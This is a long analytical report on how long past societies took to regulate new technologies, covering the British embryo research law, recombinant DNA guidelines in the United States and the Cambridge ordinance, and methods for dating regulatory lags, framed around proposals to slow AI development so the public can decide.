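# How long past societies took to deliberate and legislate on new technologies

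## Why the length of past debates matters, and how technologies come to be regulated

Most new technologies come into use before legislatures write laws for them. When one alarms the public, people can argue for years before a statute settles what they may do with it. The length of that delay now matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers, company heads and campaigners want to slow AI development, partly so that the public can decide about it. Their proposal raises the question of how much time that decision would need.

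No country has finished deciding what to do about advanced AI, so the nearest evidence is how long democracies took to decide about earlier technologies. A lag is the time from a stated start point to a stated end point. The start is often public alarm, when concern about a technology spreads from specialists to the press, the public or the legislature. The end point of most interest is settled law, meaning a binding rule that is in force and that the main parties have stopped trying to overturn. The lag can be ten years even when a parliament spends only a few months on a bill, because the argument may start long before the bill or continue long after it.

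### The argument that a slowdown buys time

The argument starts from the claim that a democracy should authorize any technology whose effects are large and lasting. Authorization here means that elected bodies, after public debate, allow a technology to proceed and set the conditions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) bases this claim on the nature of law, arguing that law is legitimate because the political community is its author. AI developers also write rules that affect the public, but they do so inside companies, which the public does not recognize as having that authority. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) likewise objects that "no one voted for" the race to build machines that could replace people.

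An older version of this argument comes from biology. In June 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a public hearing on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Vellucci argued that the research stood to affect everyone, so "the debate must take place in the public forum". *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, a historical essay in Issues in Science and Technology that retells the episode, concludes that scientists' voluntary restraint has rarely, if ever, been enough. That gives some support for involving the public, but the claim is fundamentally a moral one, and no record of past debates could prove it. Not everyone who accepts it wants parliaments to do the authorizing. Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both national governments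 and AI companies.

Authorization takes time. Cambridge took about eight months to get from Vellucci's hearing to a city ordinance, even though its review board met twice a week through the autumn and the decision covered only laboratories within the city. National legislatures are slower. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the US Congress can take "several years" to act. He thinks this slowness often has good reasons, since governments hold grave powers and should not use them hastily.

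AI may advance faster than that. In 2022, by Amodei's account, AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code. Four years later they were doing most of the programming at the leading AI developers. Amodei, who sells the technology, forecasts that another year or two of the same trend could produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Recent evidence is consistent with his forecast. Karen Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI now does more of the work. Legal scholars have long written about the "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change.

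If all of this is right, slowing AI could give society the time it lacks. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, arguing that society may need "the option to buy time", partly to strengthen oversight. Other proposals would make the length of a halt depend on public decisions. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate, describes a "regulatory pause" that would last until social and political preparations were complete. A 2025 statement reproduced in the AI Safety Newsletter calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". A halt on those terms has no fixed length, so anyone who supports one has reason to want an estimate of how long the public would take to decide.

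Suppose, to use invented figures, that a public decision takes six years and that AI at its present speed would make the decision pointless in two. The public would then need four more years. Developers could provide them by stopping work for four years, or by working at a third of their present speed so that two years of progress took six. Earlier technologies can help to estimate how long a public decision takes, but they offer very little evidence about how soon AI would make it pointless.

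A reader could also accept every premise and want government to speed up instead, which is the remedy in Kornbluh's title. The historical cases are relevant to that proposal too, because they show how governments spent the time.

### From first warning to settled law

The regulation of a new technology usually goes through eight stages: first warning, interim regime, inquiry, consultation, bill, passage, application and revision. Different people lead each stage.

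The first warning tends to come from people who work close to the technology. Physicists learned of nuclear fission in December 1938, and by the following spring one of them, Leo Szilard, was urging colleagues to stop publishing about it. Such a warning can stay among specialists for years. It may reach the public through reporters and campaigners, or through a focusing event, which is a sudden and visible harm or demonstration that moves an issue up the political agenda.

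Scientists, funders and ministries then often set up an interim regime of guidelines, voluntary licensing or a moratorium (a temporary halt to some activity) that governs the technology before a statute does. These arrangements can backfire. Some journals held back fission papers as Szilard wished, but according to Issues in Science and Technology, Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers, took their absence as confirmation that fission weapons were a serious prospect, and pressed Moscow harder.

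Where nobody sets up an interim regime, the default rule applies, and people may do whatever the general law permits until a specific law exists. The polygraph, or lie detector, was under the default rule for a long time. An American police officer, John Larson, first tried the device on a real crime in 1921. A judge refused polygraph evidence the next year, and courts later required scientific evidence to rest on methods generally accepted by scientists, but employers faced no such requirement. By 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body to Congress, estimated that more than a million people a year were taking polygraph tests for jobs outside the federal government, although its report found limited evidence that the tests were valid.

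Inquiry begins when a government or parliament asks a committee, an academy of sciences or a standing advisory council to establish the facts and recommend a policy. During or after the inquiry, a ministry holds a consultation, in which it publishes its plans and invites comments from companies, universities, churches, patients' groups and anyone else with a view. Some countries add a lay panel, a small group of non-experts who question specialists and write their own recommendations.

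Somebody then has to draft a bill. In most parliamentary systems a government department does this and ministers decide when to introduce the bill, so it can wait for years if the government has other priorities. In the United States, members of Congress introduce bills, and most of those bills never become law. In the European Union (EU), the European Commission, the Union's executive, proposes nearly all laws. Once a bill is introduced, committees amend it and the chambers vote on it. Parties sometimes allow a free vote on questions of conscience, without telling their members how to vote.

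Measuring only until a law passes can understate how long regulation took, because the law may not yet bind anyone. Ministries and agencies still have to write detailed rules and hire inspectors. Legislators often choose phased application, in which a law's duties take effect in stages after it enters into force. They may also revise the law soon after. The US Atomic Energy Act gave the government a monopoly over fissionable material after the Second World War, and Congress amended it in 1954 to bring in private companies.

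Few technologies go through the stages in this order. Vellucci held the Cambridge hearing on the same evening that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, announced its guidelines for recombinant DNA, so public consultation in that city began after the interim rules were complete. Other technologies skip the inquiry, or return to it after a law has failed. Some never get a statute during the period under study. Statisticians call these censored cases, meaning that the awaited event had not happened when observation stopped. Leaving them out would make legislatures look faster than they are. The choice of start and end points matters just as much and needs its own rules.

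### The kinds of legal instrument

"Regulated" can mean several things, and some of them take much longer to achieve than others.

| Instrument | Who makes it | What force it has |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | A ministry, funder or professional body | No legal force of its own; it works through grants, licences or reputation |
| Statute | A legislature | Binds everyone it covers until the legislature changes it or, in some countries, a court strikes it down |
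| Secondary legislation | A minister or agency, using powers that a statute grants | Binds as law, but only within those powers |
| EU directive | Usually the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' ministers) | Binds each member state to achieve a result, normally through its own national law |
| EU regulation | Usually the European Parliament and the Council | Binds people and companies directly in every member state |

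"Regulation" and "secondary legislation" can mean different things in the US and the EU. Americans use "regulation" for a rule that an agency issues under a statute, which is secondary legislation in the table. EU lawyers use "secondary legislation" for directives and regulations, because both rest on the EU's founding treaties. The terms have the table's meanings from here on.

The table omits committees of inquiry because they don't make law. A government or parliament sets one up for a limited time, chooses its members (experts, legislators, laypeople or a mixture) and gives it a question to answer. The committee takes evidence and publishes a report. Ministers can ignore the report, but the drafters of a later bill can take their main distinctions and vocabulary from it.

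The choice of instrument affects the lag. A funder can issue a guideline without waiting for a parliament, but the NIH guidelines of 1976 covered only researchers with NIH funding. An EU directive adds a second wait, often of about two years, while each member state writes its own law, and some states miss the deadline. An EU regulation avoids that wait, but its negotiators have to settle many details that a directive would leave to national parliaments.

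Officials can control a technology much faster under an existing statute than legislators can by passing a new one. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. It is hard to call this democratic authorization, since no elected body had debated whether those models should exist or on what terms.

### The Collingridge dilemma

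A public decision can also come at the wrong moment. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but by then "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

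Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were still easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Everyone can see those effects now, but change is hard. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that this is because of entrenchment, in which other technologies grow up around the first, so that altering one means altering many. Genus and Stirling draw further obstacles from Collingridge's work. Rival firms or countries compete to perfect the same design and stop looking for alternatives, experts defend what they know, and large projects with long lead times are slow to correct.

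Amodei's account of AI policy follows the same pattern. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but could not tell what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risk, so the company backed laws that only required developers to disclose their safety practices. By mid-2026 Amodei judged the risks clear enough for mandatory testing, and worried that governments were already at least a year behind. This is a company's explanation of its own lobbying, and a critic could read it as a reason for delaying binding rules, but it does show how short the useful period for a decision might be.

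Collingridge did not believe that public debate about technology was futile, although the dilemma, taken literally, implies that it is. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge never called the problem insurmountable. Collingridge's remedy was to prefer "corrigible" decisions, ones whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. A statute with a review date would be a modest example. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can estimate in a technology's early days how much of it is worth buying. Croy's better point, I think, is that knowledge arrives gradually.

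Most technologies spend much of their history in a middle period, when people know something about their effects and still have time to act on it. The effects of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of any car in 1908.

The record since 1980 supports Croy. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, notes that industrial democracies have cut many kinds of pollution and made civil aviation extraordinarily safe. A new machine often carries a familiar hazard, such as a known pollutant, so regulators can act without first having to learn its effects. Even so, the law tended to come late. Millions of polluting cars, for example, were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. Risks from laboratory research have been easier to control, because public funders can attach conditions or halt the work while experts assess it.

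Control has been slower and more contentious where scientists had only just discovered how a harm came about. According to the article, trouble is also likely where the harm depends on how people choose to use a product, and where a single name covers a loose group of activities, as it does for genetically modified organisms, cloning and AI. If this analysis is right, lags should vary considerably between technologies, and an average would be a poor guide to AI.

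This report covers recombinant DNA in the United States, embryo research in Britain, genetic engineering in West Germany, the Danish consensus conferences, genetically modified organisms in Europe, embryonic stem cells, atomic energy, thalidomide, data protection, online safety, and the first AI statutes, including the EU AI Act.

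## Choosing the start and end points of the measurement

The same law can seem quick or slow to pass depending on the start and end points chosen. The measured time can vary widely for British law on human embryos, which governs both fertility treatment and embryo research. That law grew out of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body.

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in July 1978. The British government set up an inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock in July 1982 and published its report on 18 July 1984, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1984). Ministers introduced a bill on 22 November 1989, and the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* became law when it received royal assent on 1 November 1990. Its licensing rules took effect on 1 August 1991, but anyone who had applied for a licence by then could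 carry on for up to a year while waiting for a decision.

| Start of the count | Years to royal assent (November 1990) | Years to licensing (August 1991) | Years to the end of the transition (August 1992) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First IVF birth, July 1978 | 12.3 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Inquiry set up, July 1982 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Inquiry's report, July 1984 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Bill introduced, November 1989 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

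By choosing different start or end points, someone who wanted to show that Parliament acts fast could accurately cite under a year, and a critic could accurately cite fourteen years.

The end point also depends on how the subject is defined. The Warnock inquiry also covered surrogacy, and Parliament banned commercial surrogacy agencies in 1985, about a year after the report. A minister called that a "suitably quick response" (Hansard, 1988). A measurement of how long it took to regulate "reproductive technology" could therefore end five years earlier than one for embryo research.

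### A test for each point

| Point | Test | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Start:* technical feasibility | Someone has published a working demonstration | The earliest time a law could have mattered | Whether anyone outside the field noticed |
| *Start:* first expert warning | A specialist has objected on the record to a particular use | When people could have known of the problem | What the public thought |
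| *Start:* first mass press coverage | General newspapers and broadcasters cover it for weeks | When the public heard of it | Whether the news worried them |
| *Start:* first official inquiry | A government or parliament has appointed a body to report | When politicians took responsibility | The concern that led to the appointment |
| *End:* first binding rule | Someone who breaks it can face a legal penalty | When the law first limited what people could do | How little the rule may cover |
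| *End:* assent or signature | The date on the statute | When the legislature finished deciding | Whether the law binds anyone yet |
| *End:* entry into force | The start date in the statute or in a later order | When the law took effect | Sections that ministers held back |
| *End:* full application | The last duty applies to the last group | When the new system is complete | The time when most of it already worked |
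| *End:* last serious attempt at repeal | Years pass without another | Whether the decision lasted | Recent laws, which are too young to judge |

Even if the measurement starts at technical feasibility, which looks like the most objective point, people can disagree about what has to be feasible. In a lecture reported by the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, the gynaecologist Peter Braude counted twelve years from Louise Brown's birth to the Act, then asked whether the story began there. The physiologist Robert Edwards had fertilised human eggs in a laboratory in 1968 and published the result in 1969, more than 21 years before the Act. The earlier date is arguably the right one for embryo research, since scientists can study an embryo in a dish whether or not anyone can turn it into a baby. The measurement could also start later, once the technique had spread. Mulkay, in the *Introduction*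 to *The Embryo Research Debate*, notes that more than a hundred IVF clinics had opened around the world by 1984.

*Regulatory lags for new technology 2013 notes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines regulatory lag as the time between a technology becoming feasible and rules being made in response. One of its examples is high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. This became possible in about 1998 but stayed marginal until 2005. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged in what became known as the flash crash, and on 10 June the Securities and Exchange Commission published new rules for halting trading. The lag was about twelve years if measured from feasibility, or five weeks if measured from the crash. The end point is also debatable, because the rules dealt with sudden price falls and left most high-frequency trading alone.

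Expert warnings are harder to date. In February 1971 Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe asked the Medical Research Council, a public funder, to support their work, and the council refused. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) explains that the council thought it would be unethical to place IVF embryos in women without satisfactory evidence that the children would face no added risk of abnormality. The objection was therefore on record seven years before the first IVF birth. But a historian who keeps looking will often find an earlier warning, so the start date depends partly on how thorough the search was.

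The end point is also hard to choose. The date of assent is clear, but most of the 1990 Act was not yet in force that day. Ministers brought the Act into force in stages, as their 1991 commencement order shows. A few sections took effect on 7 November 1990, others on 8 July 1991 so that clinics could apply for licences, and nearly all the rest on 1 August 1991. The order left out one section, on a procedure for making some couples the legal parents of a child, so even the last column of the first table does not show when the whole Act applied.

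Britain also had an interim regime, run by the Voluntary Licensing Authority, which the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists formed in 1985. It inspected laboratories and issued licences, but scientists faced no legal penalty for ignoring it, so it does not count as a binding rule. It gained some legal weight at the end, when the 1991 order allowed a research project to continue through the transition only if the voluntary body, by then renamed, had already licensed it.

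### Dating public alarm

Public alarm begins when concern spreads beyond specialists, and it is distinct from the four start points in the table. Researchers can look for its beginning in press coverage, opinion polls and parliamentary records.

After a dispute over genetically modified (GM) food, the British Parliament commissioned a study of the media coverage, *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000). Durant and Lindsey collected coverage from eleven national newspapers and four radio and television programmes between 8 January and 8 June 1999. They coded each newspaper article by its features and counted the articles by week. Coverage climbed from the start of February. On 12 February the Guardian printed a letter from about twenty scientists backing Arpad Pusztai, a researcher who had said that GM potatoes harmed rats, and the story led the national news for the next week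 or so.

The study also recorded who wrote the articles, which may be a better sign of alarm than how many articles there were. Political journalists wrote about 40% of the news reports even in January, before the peak. Science and technology correspondents never wrote more than 15%.

But a peak can be a misleading start date. By the end of 1998, a supermarket chain had dropped GM ingredients from its own products, and the government's conservation adviser had called for a three-year moratorium on commercial planting. EU rules on labelling GM food had taken effect that September. Dating the alarm from its peak in February 1999 would put the labelling rules five months before the alarm began. The count should start when concern first rises and stays up, even if it peaks much later.

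The volume of press coverage can also mislead, so somebody has to read the articles as well as count them. Newspapers around the world reported Louise Brown's birth, but *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, a history of the embryo research debate, describes the first reaction as excitement and says a more critical view developed later. Tone can also soften while coverage continues. In November 1987 two mass-circulation papers, The Sun and Today, greeted the government's plans for embryo research with references to Frankenstein. Mulkay (1996), in *Frankenstein and the Debate over Embryo Research*, examined 85 press items from the six months to May 1990, while the bill was before Parliament. More than thirty strongly opposed the research, but by then the same mass-circulation papers were printing stories about happy mothers and healthy babies.

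Polls measure opinion more directly, but the wording of the question can change the result a lot. In April 1985 the pollster Marplan found 32% support for embryo research. When it asked about research that would help to eliminate genetic diseases, support rose to 51%. A single poll is therefore weak evidence of alarm. A series that repeats the same question is much better, though pollsters rarely start one before a subject is in the news.

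Parliamentary questions are exactly dated and completely recorded, but they also reflect what campaigners ask legislators to raise. Only early questions help to date the start of the measurement. Members of Parliament asked in March 1986, November 1986 and July 1989 when the government would legislate on embryos, but the alarm was already years old, so these questions are better evidence of impatience than of when the alarm began.

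In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs proposed an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages: a problem exists but few people notice it, the public discovers it with alarm, people realise what a solution would cost, interest declines, and the issue settles at a low level of attention. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compared public concern about issues with changes in the organisation of the US government, and found that the changes peaked while concern was at its highest or just afterwards. A burst of new offices and committees should therefore follow soon after public alarm, which gives a rough check on the date chosen for the alarm. Such a burst would be a poor guide to when a statute will arrive. Ministers can appoint a committee in weeks, but Britain's embryo statute came eight years after the committee.

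That committee's appointment in July 1982 does help to date the British alarm. In 1984 the minister Norman Fowler told the Commons that the government had set up the inquiry because some developments "were causing public concern". That may not have been the only reason, since Chadwick and Wilson (2018) argue in *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK* that politicians of the 1980s no longer wanted medical researchers to settle such ethical questions alone. Mulkay dates the public debate from the Warnock report of 1984, but July 1982 is the better choice because concern strong enough to make ministers appoint an inquiry has already spread beyond specialists. The true date may be somewhat earlier.

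### Elapsed time, deliberation and waiting

The time between the start of an inquiry and the passage of a law can be much longer than the time spent deliberating. About 100 months passed between the start of the Warnock inquiry and royal assent. The inquiry took 24 of them. The government then invited comments on the report for about five months, and according to Hansard (1988) it ran a second consultation from December 1986 to June 1987, which drew almost 200 detailed responses. The bill was in Parliament for a little over 11 months. These stages total about 46 months, less than half of the full period.

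Even that figure is high. Hansard's list of Lords debates and its general index show that the bill came before the Lords on 12 days and the Commons on 4, not counting sittings of a smaller committee. The first of those days was a formality, but others were very full. Hansard's *Lords Sitting of 7 December 1989* contains 60,822 words on the bill, which would take nearly seven hours to speak at an ordinary pace.

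Much of the remaining time was spent waiting for a parliamentary slot, a place among the bills a government makes time for each year. Ministers promised a bill "as soon as practicable" in March 1986. That November they postponed it to the next Parliament, and in July 1989 they still gave no date. The magazine The Scientist had reported on the government's plans in *UK Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo* and expected the bill the following autumn, but it seems to have arrived a year after that.

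The line between waiting and deliberating is disputed. *Political parties and ministerial tactics* (Mulkay, 1997) describes how critics accused the government of "making consultation a substitute for action". Ministers replied that they had to stay neutral while Parliament had no settled view. Both accounts have some merit. During some of the apparently empty months, officials were drafting and campaigners were lobbying. Opponents of embryo research dominated the debates in Parliament until opinion began to turn in 1988, so an earlier vote could well have produced a ban.

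This distinction affects any estimate of how long a decision about AI would take. A government that made AI its first priority could skip most of the wait for legislative time, but it would find it harder to speed up an inquiry, and harder still to speed up a change of mind. Where the records allow, the report should therefore note how much of each lag was spent on formal deliberation.

### Cases that do not fit

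Embryo research in the Netherlands was a censored case in 1999, because the country had not yet passed a statute on it. Dutch politicians had argued over it, but Kirejczyk (1999) reports in *Parliamentary cultures and human embryos* that the sponsors of several bills withdrew them before they reached Parliament. At least twenty years had already passed since the first IVF birth. The lag has to be recorded as a minimum, because entering it as exactly twenty years would treat the wait as finished.

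Other laws change after they pass. In August 2000 the British government announced that it would widen the purposes for which scientists could use embryos, and Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2000) records a debate on the plan that November. The change took effect in 2001, and in 2008 Parliament thoroughly revised the 1990 Act. Scientists could still use embryos for research if they had a licence, which was the Act's central rule. Legislators update most laws eventually, so amendments like these should not count against a settlement, but an attempt to reverse its central permission or ban should.

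The 2001 change also adapted an older law to something new. Scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, and *The politics of cloning* traces how Parliament extended the 1990 Act to cover research on them. One could call the lag zero, because using an embryo already required a licence, or about two years, because the old list of permitted purposes did not include most stem cell work. Two years is more useful, since there was a new question to settle. But ministers could settle it through secondary legislation, without a new bill, so the case belongs in a separate group from laws written from scratch.

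### The two standard measures

The cases that follow use two measures, both starting from public alarm. For the start date, at least two kinds of evidence, such as press coverage and parliamentary questions, should show concern beyond specialists.

The first measure is the lag from alarm to the first binding national rule. It ends on the day the rule's main duties take effect nationwide, whether the rule was made for the technology or extended to it. City ordinances and voluntary licences do not count. An EU regulation counts from the day its main duties apply, and a directive from the day a member state's own law puts it into effect. For British embryo research the lag is nine years, from July 1982 to August 1991. The date of passage is also worth giving, because that is when the legislature finished deciding.

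The second measurement is the lag from alarm to settled law. It ends when the last serious attempt to overturn the rule fails or, if nobody makes one, on the day the rule begins to bind. An attempt is serious if it would reverse the central permission or ban and has the support of the government, a main opposition party or a majority in one chamber. The law counts as settled only if five years then pass without another serious attempt. Five years is arbitrary, but in most democracies it is long enough to include a general election, which gives opponents a chance to win power and try again. The EU AI Act cannot count as settled before 2030, because its first duties began to apply only in 2025.

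## Guidelines in place of a statute: recombinant DNA in the United States, 1971 to 1979

American molecular biologists halted some of their own recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and by 1976 a federal agency had written detailed safety rules. Congress then considered at least a dozen bills on the subject and passed none.

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from two sources with an enzyme and joining a piece from one to a carrier from the other, such as a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that many bacteria carry). They then put the joined molecule into a living cell, usually a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies.

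### From a telephone call to a voluntary halt

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and on 28 June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object, fearing that the altered bacteria might spread cancer-causing DNA among people. According to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the affair in the magazine *Distillations*, Berg was indignant but backed away from that part of the experiment.

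For the next three years the worry stayed mostly among scientists. Donald Fredrickson, who had a large part in later events as head of the NIH from 1975 to 1981, describes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) a meeting on the dangers of tumour viruses that Berg organised in January 1973. The meeting's published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA. Within months two other Californian researchers, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed a far simpler version of the technique, which Berg said "made it possible for anybody to do anything".

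Boyer described the results in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, an informal research meeting in New England. Two scientists there asked for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, those who had not yet left voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem and to publish their request. The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee met for one day in April 1974.

The result was *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974. It asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they lacked. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The letter also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and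 called for an international meeting early in 1975. Its signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Nobody had the power to punish a scientist who ignored the letter. Yet *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study of the episode for a research institute concerned with AI risk, concludes that scientists everywhere observed the halt. Some funders reinforced it, as in France, where a state research body imposed much the same restrictions through its grants. Scientists were probably also more willing to comply because the halt was partial and the letter had promised a meeting within months.

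### Asilomar

About 150 scientists met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 60 came from outside the United States. Berg chose the guests, nearly all of them molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

For three days the scientists argued about which experiments were dangerous, without the data to settle it. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained what might happen to them in court if somebody fell ill. Berg later recalled that the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience". The organisers stayed up that night to write a statement, and the participants approved it the next day with only four or five hands raised against it. Those opposed included Cohen, one of the inventors of the technique, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, and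 Joshua Lederberg.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) replaced the halt with the principle that experiments with greater estimated risk needed stronger containment. It set out four levels of precaution, from the ordinary routines of a clinical laboratory to sealed rooms with air locks. It still called for scientists to defer a few experiments entirely, such as copying genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous microbes, and it advised starting with strict rules and relaxing them as knowledge grew. The day after the conference, the new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

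The public warning came three years after Pollack's private one. Rules followed seven months later, but they applied only to scientists who took federal money.

### What the NIH guidelines banned, graded and left out

The NIH committee spent most of 1975 turning the Asilomar statement into detailed guidelines. Its members thought they had finished in December, but Fredrickson, who had no legal duty to consult anyone, insisted on a public hearing, held in February 1976. The guidelines came out on 23 June 1976, and NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

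Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists six classes of experiment that researchers were not to attempt:

- using DNA from the more dangerous disease-causing organisms or from certain tumour viruses
- deliberately transferring genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum
- making plant diseases more virulent or able to attack more species
- releasing any recombinant organism into the environment
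- giving microbes a drug resistance that they do not acquire naturally, if this could make a useful drug less effective
- growing more than ten litres of a recombinant known to make a harmful product, unless the committee granted an exception

Other experiments could go ahead under graded containment. Physical containment ran from P1, which meant standard good practice, to P4, which required an isolated facility. A P3 laboratory had to have safety cabinets and lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air would flow in. A second scale, from EK1 to EK3, covered the microbes. Most researchers used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually settle in the human bowel. EK2 required a version so weakened that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and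 Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Each experiment with *E. coli* had a required level on both scales, so that one barrier might hold if the other failed.

The guidelines bound the NIH's own laboratories and everyone who worked under its grants and contracts. Other federal research agencies soon agreed to apply them to the work they funded. Companies that funded their own research had no legal duty to follow them. The main sanction was the loss of funding, a serious threat to universities because the NIH supported most of the research in the field.

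The guidelines were no easier to change than laws, although guidelines are supposed to be. Revising them took about two years, longer than the 16 months between Asilomar and the original version. Fredrickson, the former NIH director, concedes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months they clearly needed revision. The drafters had consulted too few experts on infectious disease and had included no procedure for making changes. The committee began a new version in January 1977, which took effect on 2 January 1979 after two public hearings, a long review by the NIH's parent department and some 170 letters of comment. The revision exempted many experiments, lowered the containment required for others and handed some decisions back to research institutions. The department also added 14 members to the advisory committee, six of them non-biologists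 (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

### A city decides for itself

Mayor Vellucci held a hearing on recombinant DNA in Cambridge on the day the guidelines appeared, because Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory. At a second hearing on 7 July, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" halt, according to *Current Opinion*, an account by Science for the People, an activist group that had helped to raise the alarm. The halt covered only work at P3 and P4, and the council later extended it by three months.

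The council also asked for a citizens' review board. Some people wanted a board of supporters and opponents with a few neutral members, but the city manager rejected that idea in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). The members were local residents. According to Cambridge Day, there were seven, including a physician, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, and none had experience of biological research. They had to decide whether P3 work might harm public health in the city. They visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and held a debate between two Nobel laureates, David Baltimore for the research and George Wald against it.

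In December 1976, after about four months of meetings, the board recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines with some additions. The council agreed on 7 February 1977. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that the vote was unanimous and included Vellucci, who had wanted a ban. The ordinance of the City of Cambridge (1977) made the NIH guidelines, with any later amendments, binding within the city. One of its extra rules required institutions to write a manual of their procedures before starting work.

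Opinions differed on whether this had been worth the time. The Economist's *One city's concern* described it as seven months of delay to research at two great universities. But Wald and the biochemist Matthew Meselson, who disagreed about the research, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them. The resulting rules were only slightly stricter than the NIH's, but the process widened their acceptance, since a council that had split 5 to 4 in July was unanimous by February. The board had an easier job than a legislature would have had, because the NIH had already written the technical standards.

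### Why Congress did not legislate

Senator Edward Kennedy, who led the Senate's health subcommittee, held a hearing on genetic engineering two months after Asilomar. He complained that the scientists were making public policy "in private". According to Spivak's survey of how Congress reacted to four biomedical breakthroughs, Kennedy proposed a national commission to study such advances. The Senate passed the bill to create it in May 1976, but the bill died in the House.

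In February 1977 Senator Dale Bumpers and Representative Richard Ottinger introduced companion bills, the first attempts to regulate the research directly. Ottinger's proposals included fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment. On 1 April Kennedy introduced S. 1217, the administration's bill to extend the guidelines to all research in the country. He then rewrote it to create an 11-member commission, with a non-scientist majority, to license laboratories. The bill cleared its committee in July but never reached the Senate floor. A milder House bill, H.R. 11192, followed in February 1978. It also cleared committee but went no further.

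Published counts of the bills range from 12 to 16, partly because they cover different periods and kinds of bill. Fredrickson counts 12 bills to regulate DNA research in the 95th Congress (1977 and 1978). Spivak counts 14 "unique" bills from the release of the guidelines to the end of 1978, treating near-identical versions as one but including some bills that would only have set up a study commission. Distillations gives 16 bills by 1978 without listing them, and may count some versions separately.

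Scientists' lobbying was one reason the legislation failed. In February 1977 the NIH invited leading researchers to read extracts from the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties, and researchers who had been indifferent soon became alarmed. Berg told Congress that controls on the content and methods of research would "stultify the creativity and initiative" behind the technique. Norton Zinder pleaded with senators to act "with extreme care and without haste". Both had signed the 1974 letter, whose warning had helped prompt the proposed controls. Kennedy eventually withdrew his support for S. 1217.

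New evidence also weakened the public case for a law, which had rested largely on a fear of escaped germs. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, researchers judged that nobody was likely to turn *E. coli* K-12 into an epidemic germ by accident. By February 1978, Berg could point to more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA and no sign of harm.

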